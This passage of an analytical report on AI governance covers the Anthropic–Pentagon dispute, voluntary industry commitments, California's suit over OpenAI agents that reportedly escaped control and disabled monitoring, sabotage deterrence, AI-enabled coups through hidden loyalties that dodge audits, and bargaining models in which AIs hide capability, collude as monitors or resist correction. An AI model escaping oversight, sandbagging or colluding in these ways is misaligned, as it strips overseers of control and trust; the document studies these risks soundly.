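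The human who approves a strike is supposed to be responsible for it, but a final approval gives little protection if the officer has no time to look for an old photograph or a missing update. A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, which suggests why people would want to know how long officers spent on the school. The average doesn't show that, because many officers could have worked at once and they may have prepared some targets long before.

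The dispute with Anthropic may have made such questions harder to ask. Michael distrusted the company partly because one of its executives had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an earlier military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection. Developers who learn that a question can count against them will probably ask fewer, even when the answer would help them find a fault.

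### The commitment signed at the White House

On 29 September, days after the ruling in Washington, Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards that they called "morally binding". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that the signing came amid growing calls for tighter limits on powerful AI. The standards have four layers, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and leave room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

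The usefulness of the outside auditor, which looks like the most promising part, depends on who reads the audit. The document sends the audit to an independent committee. In a critical commentary, Görgen reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that this committee is each company's own board of directors. No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the agreement, without specifying them. Trump said that the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory matters. He also suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, but did not name its members or describe its powers.

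A board can dismiss a chief executive, so an alarming audit could still matter. But directors also answer to investors who want the next model released on time. The commitment may give boards better information about risks they were already responsible for, but it gives nobody outside the company a right to see that information or order a pause.

Trump compared the document to a constitution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, though constitutions usually give somebody the power to enforce them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have separately discussed creating their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would define how companies report incidents. This could be useful because companies currently report them in different ways or not at all, but it would also let the companies decide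 what counts as an incident.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used existing state law to sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings, monitored its experiments badly and misled the public about its safety practices. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community.

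Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 occasions when agents under test had escaped its control, and that it had made only 27 of these public. A court has not yet tested these figures. If they are right, investigators learned of more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily.

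Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices. He also wants any profits from the alleged violations and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If the court instead found that they had misled a million users and counted each user separately, they would owe $5 billion. The orders are likely to matter more either way, because a judge could require particular safeguards and punish the company for ignoring them.

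OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. It is somewhat unfair to sue the company whose failure became public. A ruling against OpenAI would not directly bind its competitors, and it could lead them to disclose less. But Bonta claims that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If he wins on that point, companies might have to take their voluntary commitments more seriously, including the one they signed at the White House.

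Lawsuits are a slow way to control an AI system. California can seek documents, orders and money, but it has no inspectors inside OpenAI and no way to shut down its systems. Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A judge who learns of such a failure months later can do little about the agents involved.

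### Preventing abuse and responding to emergencies

If several parties must approve a use, an abusive one is less likely to go ahead, but so is an urgent and legitimate one. Suppose three parties must agree, and each independently refuses half of abusive requests and a tenth of legitimate ones. Only 12.5% of abusive requests would get through, compared with 50% if one party decided alone. But 27% of legitimate requests would fail, compared with 10%.

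When suppliers compete for the same contract, one supplier's refusal is only a weak veto, because the customer needs just one of them to agree. If four suppliers each independently refused an abusive request half the time, at least one would agree 94% of the time. Anthropic's refusal was a weak veto, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the ban. In practice, refusals are unlikely to be independent once every supplier has seen what happened to the first company that refused.

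The courts were a better check on the government than Anthropic was. Judge Lin suspended the ban 27 days after Trump announced it, and nobody had to find the Pentagon a new supplier. Even so, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a government contract, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban still stood despite the injunction, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

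There is less evidence that divided authority slows people down in an emergency. OpenAI could have stopped its agents in July without anyone's permission, but it failed to because it didn't know what they were doing. An outside body with access to its records might have noticed sooner. Giving more parties the power to stop a system differs from requiring more of them to approve a stop, because any one of them can act without waiting for the rest.

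This arrangement seems sensible for tests inside an AI company, because a mistaken shutdown wastes only a few days of work. Military systems are a harder case. If a supplier could switch off a model during a battle, it would have the power that Michael first accused Anthropic of holding, and a mistaken shutdown could lead to deaths.

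## Rival states, small groups and open models

American courts could rule on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon because both sides answer to American law. No court has that kind of authority over the United States and China. Courts also can't do much about an official who secretly commands an army's AI systems, or about someone who has already downloaded a powerful model.

### Deterrence by sabotage

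*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if a state tried to build AI strong enough to dominate a rival great power, the rival would sabotage the project. The paper proposes turning this threat of sabotage into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state holds back because it expects the others to sabotage any bid for dominance. Its clearest example of such a bid is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. A state that tried this might gain a decisive strategic advantage or lose control of the resulting AI, and its rivals would have reason to stop it in either case.

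An attacker could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if those failed. As a last resort, it could attack targets unrelated to AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe AI projects as easy targets because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the best chips come from a fragile supply chain.

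States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Allies' sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. But Iran was retaliating in a war that had already started, so the attack is weak evidence about whether a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI research.

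A nuclear deterrent threatens revenge for an attack, while MAIM threatens to act before the rival has finished. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why the timing matters. Suppose a nuclear first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth *V*, that failure costs *D*, and that there is a fixed cost *I*. The strike is worthwhile only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

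If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, a strike with a 90% chance of success needs a prize worth about 122, and one with a 10% chance needs a prize worth 9,100. Submarines and hidden missiles keep the peace by keeping that chance, π, low. In the same paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the loser can't strike back, so *D* drops out of the leader's calculation and anyone who wants to stop the leader has to do so before the leader wins.

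### What the threat has to achieve

A hypothetical example shows what deterrence by sabotage would need. Country A can race for dominance or share power with country B. To A, dominance is worth 100, sharing is worth 30, and a failed race is worth 0. Racing subtracts 10 from A's payoff.

| What A expects from B | Chance that A's bid succeeds | Value of racing to A |
|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 60% | 50 |
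| Certain sabotage that usually stops the project | 15% | 5 |
| A 40% chance of that sabotage | 42% | 32 |
| Certain sabotage that only causes a delay | 45% | 35 |

A holds back only if racing is worth less than 30, which is true only in the second row. The break-even point is a 44% chance that B finds the project and does whatever it takes to wreck it. If B detected 70% of such projects and A believed B would act on 60% of those, the chance would be 42%, just below break-even.

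Detecting a rival's progress may be the hardest part of deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres, but progress may come from new algorithms they can't see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A state that misses a breakthrough could be dominated by a rival, and one that mistakes an ordinary cloud service for a secret project could start a needless conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to notice it.

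Hendrycks and colleagues also hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach that it could detect only through inspections. The essay would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip-making or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. States would then have to give up some of AI's benefits for longer.

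Analysts disagree about whether sabotage can deter without attribution. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, say that advanced AI could disguise who was behind an attack, which is hard to do with a nuclear missile. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can deter anyway. That holds in the example, where A loses its project no matter who sabotages it. But without attribution, A might retaliate against the wrong country afterward.

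B must also be willing to carry out the threat. Suppose A's dominance would do B 100 units of harm and a war would do it 1,000. Sabotage that cuts A's chance of success from 60% to 15% reduces B's expected harm by 45 units, so it is worth doing only if the chance of starting a war is below 4.5%. If the sabotage only delays A, the limit is 1.5%. It would be hard to keep the risk that low when attacking a nuclear power. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine either power going to war over an activity that looks harmless, but adds that the United States did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

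Better security could make escalation worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and spies, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a provocation. Governments may be reluctant to hold back. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) urges the United States to fill a gap in its strategy by deterring theft and sabotage of American AI. If that succeeded, China could no longer threaten American projects in return.

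### Whether a delay is enough

According to MIRI's essay, sabotage would probably only slow a project down. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a forum post based on a quantitative model, estimates that attacks on computing power would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. In the model, destroying 90% of a country's current computing power makes little difference, because each year's new chips add more than the last year's did. Destroying chip factories causes a delay almost ten times as long, but mainly if the attacker strikes early, when there is least evidence of danger. No attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years.

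The target could also give nine-tenths of its surviving computing power to its leading AI company. In the model, this nearly offsets the effect of an attack on both data centres and factories. After a milder attack, such as a blockade of Taiwan, the company might have more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

This weakens the case for a decades-long standoff, but a delay can still decide a close race. A country that is six months ahead and loses two years falls behind, and its rival's project becomes the one worth sabotaging. MIRI's essay describes tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams kept damaging each other's projects and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to hold for some years, until states can move to a verifiable agreement.

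RAND researchers, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, object more fundamentally that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. In the example, if A could fail and still go back to sharing power, racing would be worth 30.5 even under the strongest sabotage in the table, slightly more than not racing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make A spend money on defences and reveal its intentions, and might push it towards safer methods, which is a much more modest claim than that A would stop.

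All of these arguments assume that the winner of the race would dominate. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, disputes this, arguing that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which could sometimes prove unworkable (CNAS 2026). Wildeford and Delaney add that China could probably steal an American model's weights. If either argument is right, control between states may remain contested even if no one bombs a data centre.

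### Coups that need few people

A coup normally needs many helpers, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could replace most of these helpers with AI. They say the danger comes from whom the systems obey and who can use them.

A system has a singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person. For example, a head of state might order that the army's AI systems follow his instructions even when those instructions are illegal. Officials and judges could at least see this happening and object.

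A secret loyalty is harder to resist, because the system appears to serve its institution while advancing someone else's interests. An executive at an AI company, a rogue employee or a foreign spy might try to plant one. If the system then helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, as in EleutherAI's self-propagation.

Exclusive access to an AI system can be dangerous even if the system isn't disloyal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next system before anyone else does. Without proper oversight, they could use it to plan, hack or persuade on a scale that nobody outside the company could match. Keeping the strongest models for internal use, which some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI support, would increase this danger.

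An institution can appear to fully control an AI system that serves one person. Imagine a defence ministry whose AI agents manage supplies, communications and drones. The minister sets the agents' goals, auditors read their logs, and the agents obey in every exercise. They would side with a particular general, but only if two people claimed to be the lawful president. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the ministry gets a "yes" for every goal it has tested. If only one in a million possible situations would reveal the loyalty, an audit of 10,000 random situations would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

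Researchers have begun to test how well audits cope with this problem. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), they gave models of three sizes a hidden loyalty and then tried to detect it from the models' outward behaviour. Auditors did better when they knew whom the model was loyal to, but detection rates remained low overall. Checking the training data was much more reliable. Such checks help against a rogue employee or a spy, but less against a chief executive who can decide which data the checkers see, so outsiders would need access to the data too.

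The judges in Washington who worried about what ordinary testing can miss therefore had some experimental support. The experiment shows that a hidden loyalty can escape certain audits, but not that anyone has planted one in a deployed system or that a model could carry out a coup.

Governments have long protected themselves from coups by dividing armed force among rival services. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies the idea to AI, which makes a state more capable but leaves its leaders dependent on agents and the companies that run them. Dividing power helps only if no coalition can block every way of regaining control. Suppose a country has three ways to stop its military agents: the ministry can cancel their passwords, the developer can supply a clean model, and the generals can call in human troops. If all three rely on the same cloud provider, whoever controls that provider can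 block them all. Adding a fourth method that uses the same provider wouldn't fix this, but a radio network outside it would help a great deal.

A leader may not need a coup. According to the same paper, democracies now erode more often because elected leaders extend their own powers. AI systems loyal only to the leader could make each extension easier to enforce, and people might be unable to identify a single day when the leader seized power.

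### Models that anyone can run

Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several parties access to powerful AI, so that no small group monopolizes it. Open-weight models provide the widest access.

Open models are not far behind the best closed models that the public can use. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the strongest open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in May that the average lag since January had been four months.

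How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill and on how the lag is measured. The best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, trails closed models by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models* looks for scores that a closed model reached first and an open model reached later. In one case, it records a gap of about ten months for an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, although the model's actual gap was smaller. These comparisons exclude models that companies keep for internal use. An AI company's staff may therefore be much more than 93 days ahead of the public, which limits how much open models protect against exclusive access.

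When a company discovers a dangerous fault in a closed model, it can change the model, shut it down or block some users. It can't do any of this with downloaded copies of an open model. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer can't see what people ask the model to do, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

The same independence benefits honest users. If the invented hospital network had run its booking agents itself, it could have kept the older version, and its frail patients would not have had to wait longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market. It also reports that the US government debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

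Each new user of a model gains some control, but also makes it harder for everyone to stop the worst user. If 10,000 organisations run a model, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of using it for a serious attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is 63%. A malicious user might already be able to attack web browsers, because developers often publish a security fix some time before users receive it. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI showed in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers can deliver updates faster, but neither they nor the maker of GLM-5.3 can withdraw the model from people who already have it.

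The lag gives defenders some warning. If a closed model learns today how to break into a common kind of software, defenders may have about half a year before an open model can do the same.

### Improvements that come after training

That warning may be shorter than the benchmarks suggest, since people can make a model more capable without training a new one. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. Users can let the model use more computing power on each task (an inference gain), connect it to tools or other agents (a systems gain), or give it access to data and equipment that its developer never had, such as a government's secret files (an asset gain).

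Extra thinking time has already helped weaker models catch up. With a new technique for using it, a small open-weight Qwen model performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Most safety rules for advanced AI require the developer to test a model and add safeguards before release. Those tests can't cover every tool, budget and secret database that a user might add later. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out cyberattacks. Once someone knows how to build such a system, that knowledge can spread freely even if the model does not.

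Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose adding rules for the companies that build these systems and for the cloud providers that run them. A provider might notice, for example, that a customer was using an unusual amount of computing power on a task prone to misuse. Privacy law and cost are obstacles to such monitoring, and it would not cover a group with its own hardware. Goemans and colleagues accept that the underlying model still limits what anyone can achieve, but they argue that more people can reach a dangerous level of ability as the minimum rises, even if the maximum stays the same.

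These gains also complicate deterrence. A spy who watches a rival's data centres for a new training run could miss a large improvement to a model the rival finished training months ago. Asset gains also favour governments over everyone else, because few others hold classified data or military hardware.

### What people could undo

| | Who gains control | Who loses it | Whether people could reverse it |
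|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by sabotage | Each state, over its rivals' most dangerous projects | The leading state and its AI companies | Yes, by agreement, but not the damage if it leads to war |
| AI-enabled coup | One person or a small group | Everyone else, including the institution that seems to be in charge | Perhaps, if some way of stopping the systems remains outside the group |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with suitable hardware | The developer, and any state that wants to prevent a use | No, although old copies matter less as defences improve |

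A precaution against one of these outcomes can make another more likely. If a government banned open models to prevent misuse, fewer people would control the strongest AI, and one of them might use it to seize power. Strict security would protect a model's weights from theft and keep spies from making the model secretly loyal to them, but it would also leave a frightened rival with few options other than a missile strike.

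## Bargaining between humans and AI systems over shares of control

States, companies and small groups may fight over who controls AI, but capable AI systems could also compete with all of them for land, energy and influence. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a model of bargaining to test the common hope that people and AI will go on needing each other, so that cooperation stays good for both. In the model, this holds only while people have something to bargain with.

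The two sides are the human population and all the AI systems in use, and they need not hold talks. Mohseni requires only that each side can affect how well the other does, and that the split of resources depends on what each would get if they stopped cooperating. The AI systems need only act as if they had goals that can differ from human ones, and he makes no claim about AI minds.

### Better than a fight, worse than before

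A party's disagreement point is what it would get if bargaining failed. Suppose a shopkeeper earns 100 a day until a gang moves into the street. If he refuses to pay the gang, it will wreck enough of his stock to cut his income to 50, which is now his disagreement point. He agrees to pay 40 and keeps 60. Both sides prefer this deal to a fight, but the shopkeeper is worse off than he was before the gang arrived.

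In Mohseni's model, the pre-AI baseline is how well off people were before AI. People who hope for a lasting partnership with AI systems expect to do better than this baseline, but bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement point, which is what they would get without a deal. That can be much lower than the baseline, and AI systems could lower it further without threatening anyone, by outbidding people for land and energy.

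### The parts of the model

Humans get a share *x* of all resources, and the AI gets the rest.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Productivity *s* | How much humans get out of each unit of resources, set at 1 before AI |
| Capability κ | How much the AI achieves towards its own goal with each unit of resources |
| Sustaining share *m* | The share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going |
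| Independence θ | The fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps if humans get less than *m* |
| Alignment α | The weight the AI puts on human welfare, from 0 to 1 |
| Human cost of conflict δ | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| AI's cost of conflict γ | The output the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
| Bargaining power *p* | The AI's other advantages, such as patience and speed |

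In slightly simpler notation than the original, human welfare is

*H*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*sx*)

Before AI, humans had everything (*x* = 1) and *s* was 1, so the baseline *B* is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With AI's help they can reach the same level with a share of only 1/*s*. The AI's output is

*G*(*x*) = κ(1 − *x*) if *x* is at least *m*, and θκ(1 − *x*) otherwise

and its payoff mixes that output with human welfare:

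*A*(*x*) = (1 − α)*G*(*x*) + α*H*(*x*)

If bargaining fails, humans get (1 − δ)*B*. The AI gets *A*(0), its payoff from holding everything without human help, minus γκ. Mohseni then applies a standard rule from economics, the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the share that maximises

(human gain)^(1 − *p*) × (AI's gain)^*p*

where each gain is the improvement over that side's disagreement point.

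### When exchange is enough

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so humans need a quarter of them to match their earlier position. Assume that sustaining human labour takes no more than a quarter of the resources, and that the AI doesn't care about people at all (α = 0). The table sets the AI's highest possible output at 100.

| Independence θ | AI's output alone | AI's output if humans get a quarter | Will the AI leave humans a quarter or more? |
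|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 75 | It can gain by doing so |
| 0.75 | 75 | 75 | Only if conflict would cost it something |
| 0.9 | 90 | 75 | Only if conflict would cost it more than 15 |
| 1 | 100 | 75 | Only if conflict would cost it more than 25 |

Exchange alone can keep humans above their baseline only if the AI's independence is below 0.75. If the AI is fully independent, humans can stay above that baseline only if they are able to destroy more than a quarter of its output. Mohseni does not count this as a partnership, because the AI would do better if humans didn't exist.

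The limit of 0.75 does not depend on the AI's capability. An AI that is a thousand times as capable produces a thousand times as much in both output columns, so the comparison doesn't change. Capability does affect threats, because humans must be able to destroy a quarter of the AI's output to deter it. If they can destroy 30 units, they can deter an AI that produces 100 units but not one that produces 1,000, because 30 units is then only 3% of its output.

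Humans won't necessarily get a good deal, even if the AI would gain from offering one. Suppose that the AI is half independent, that sustaining human labour takes 5% of resources, and that conflict would leave humans with half their pre-AI welfare. The AI would gain from leaving humans any share between 5% and 50%. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, it will offer about 9.5%. Humans will accept peacefully and end up half as well off as before AI, because a breakdown would leave them with roughly the same.

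Mohseni tried more than 16,000 combinations of parameter values. A share that was good for both sides existed in 62% of them, but humans without an aligned AI got such a share in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and aren't probabilities. Competition between AI systems for human partners would raise the human share, but only up to the full value of human cooperation, 1 − θ, which falls to zero as the AI becomes independent.

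Biology has some precedents for what happens to a partner that stops being useful. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the same job. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell steeply once tractors and cars replaced them. Domesticated animals that are still useful survive in large numbers, but people control their breeding, which is not what optimists about partnership between humans and AI have in mind.

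### How much the AI would have to care

Once an AI no longer needs humans and has little to fear from them, they stay above their baseline only if it cares about them enough. For a fully independent AI with nearly all the bargaining power, the alignment required is

α* = κ / (κ + *s*/e)

With *s* at 4, this is 0.40 when capability is 1, 0.87 when it is 10 and 0.985 when it is 100. A more capable AI gives up more output by leaving a quarter of all resources to humans, so it must care more about them to accept the loss. The exact numbers mean little because they depend on the units used to compare human welfare with the AI's output, but in any fixed units the value approaches 1 as capability grows.

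This result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, that the value an AI gets from extra resources grows without limit relative to their value to humans. The goal of finding as many prime numbers as possible fits the premise, but the goal of keeping a building warm does not. Mohseni also ran the model with goals whose value did not grow with capability. In the cases where humans were weakest, the median alignment required was 0.51, compared with 0.98 under the premise. The required alignment also stays well below 1 if human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability.

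Training could also produce an AI that cares about something slightly different from human welfare, such as what people say in satisfaction surveys. If only half of that target is real welfare and the rest doesn't depend on the human share, a nominal alignment of 0.9 has the same effect as 0.82.

### Control as a separate share

People might receive plenty of resources and still be unable to correct the AI. Mohseni's theorem on control covers this case, which is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement. Humans bargain over a share *x* of the resources and a share *k* of control, meaning the ability to correct the AI. They put a weight *c* on control and 1 − *c* on consumption. Each unit of control gives them a probability ρ of correcting the AI. If they do, the AI loses whatever it would have achieved.

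If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, and no amount of consumption would make up for losing all control, then humans stay above their baseline only if

α ≥ ρ*g* / (ρ*g* + *c*)

where *g*, between 0 and 1, is how far the AI achieves its goal at the agreed share. Suppose that humans weigh control and consumption equally and that *g* is 1. If corrections work 10% of the time, the AI needs an alignment of about 0.17. If they work 90% of the time, it needs 0.64. More effective oversight takes more away from the AI, so the AI has to care more about people to accept it.

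This requirement doesn't increase as an AI becomes more capable, and it applies even to an AI whose goals are easy to satisfy. Such an AI might feed and house everyone but still refuse to let them change what it does.

In the theorem's proof, the AI's payoff is linear in *k*, so an AI that gains from human control prefers to give humans all of it, and one that loses from it prefers to give them none. Barring an exact tie, humans end up with an intermediate share only when the AI has already pushed them down to their disagreement point and giving them less would end the deal. This all-or-nothing pattern comes partly from the linear payoff. A stable division would be easier to reach if granting humans the first few powers of correction reduced the AI's payoff only a little and granting the last few reduced it a lot.

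### Promises a stronger AI could break

A commitment problem arises when a party that is gaining power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. The other party may then act early, even though both would have preferred a binding promise. Humans, for example, might be able to stop AI from becoming more capable and independent while they still have leverage.

Mohseni's version has two periods. After the first period, humans either halt AI's development or let it continue. They halt if they expect the later agreement to leave them worse off than the present one. In one example, AI capability rises from 2 to 100, and Mohseni varies the later AI's independence and bargaining power. With no alignment, humans halt in 65% of cases where both sides could have done better by continuing. With an alignment of 0.8, the figure rises to 86%, because this AI already gives humans all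 the resources in the first period, so they have more to lose. The figure falls to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

If the AI could make a binding promise about how control would be shared later, humans would halt development only when continuing could not leave both sides better off. But the mechanism enforcing that promise would have to constrain a system that may eventually become smart enough to evade it. Mohseni therefore recommends building such mechanisms while humans can still halt development.

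Humans also have to know when to halt an AI. Suppose they can't tell whether an AI is aligned, so they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable. If being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI, and evaluators catch 30% of attempts to hide capability, hiding is worthwhile whenever its drawbacks for the AI amount to less than 7. As long as highly capable systems are fairly rare, both the aligned and the misaligned ones will hide. Deliberately failing a test would then give no evidence about an AI's goals, and halting AIs for capability alone would make the tests useless.

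### Selection among AI systems

An AI that cares about people keeps fewer resources for itself. Suppose that aligned variants leave a quarter of their resources to humans, that misaligned ones keep everything, and that each variant spreads in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and confiscate a fraction σ of its resources, misaligned variants spread faster than aligned ones whenever σ*q* is below 0.25. Monitors that catch 60% of misaligned variants and confiscate half their resources impose an average loss of 30%, which is enough to prevent this. If the detection rate falls to 40%, the average loss is 20% and the misaligned variants take over.

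Using AI systems as monitors adds a tipping point, because misaligned monitors don't report each other. If the detection rate is 60% when every monitor is aligned, the population recovers when fewer than a sixth of its members are misaligned, and becomes entirely misaligned when more are. In EleutherAI's model, by contrast, the population can settle with an uncooperative minority. Mohseni advises drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

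One very well-aligned AI would not solve the problem. When several AI systems care about humans, each would rather let the others support humans, so the most caring systems give the most and grow the slowest. If even one system with some resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to the baseline level or below. This assumes that resources determine which variants spread. Developers who copy only the systems they trust would impose a sanction in Mohseni's sense, provided they can still tell which systems are trustworthy.

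### Which humans keep leverage

An AI that depends on human workers need not pay them well. If it can buy the same input from several similar groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have without a deal (its disagreement point), even if the input is essential. A group keeps its leverage only if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips.

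In one calculation, 5% of the population controls the supply of computing power. This group stays above its baseline even with no alignment until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when independence is 0.5. But Mohseni also assumes that they have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Without those two assumptions, they would need no alignment at that level of independence. The calculation shows how much better a well-placed minority could do than everyone else, but it doesn't predict that this will happen. Controlling computing power may protect humanity on average and still leave most people dependent on whoever owns the chip factories.

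### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein are more hopeful about exchange. They start from current law, under which an AI system is property that its owner may delete at will. A misaligned AI would have reason to resist, and humans would have reason to strike first.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
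|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. A treaty not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful takeover. A simple right not to be deleted is also fragile, since it only moves value from humans to the AI. If the payoff for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer could satisfy both sides.

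Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing power, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. If each side gains 3 from every trade, it gains more from 1,667 trades than the 5,000 it would gain from an attack. AI systems with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter them. The proposal excludes rights to privacy, self-improvement and unlimited copying, which could let an AI gain power too quickly or in secret.

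The arithmetic leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades, but this is true only if the AI is patient. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than the attack is worth. For trade to be worth more, the loss per trade has to stay below 0.06%. Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium after the reform, so each side still has to trust the other to choose trade.

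The main dispute with Mohseni is over his assumption that AI stops depending on people as it improves. Salib and Goldstein point to comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour saves money by paying an accountant $300 for a return that would take her half an hour, even though she is faster at it. Similarly, an AI short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers, because human workers don't need chips to run. The argument fails if the AI is short of energy, which people also need, because it would then do better to take the energy and let them starve.

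Comparative advantage shows that people may always add something, but Mohseni replies that they must add more than the share they need. If an AI would lose 2% of its output without people, then people could stay above their baseline through exchange only if they could live as well as before on less than 2% of the resources. AI would have to make those resources more than 50 times as productive for them.

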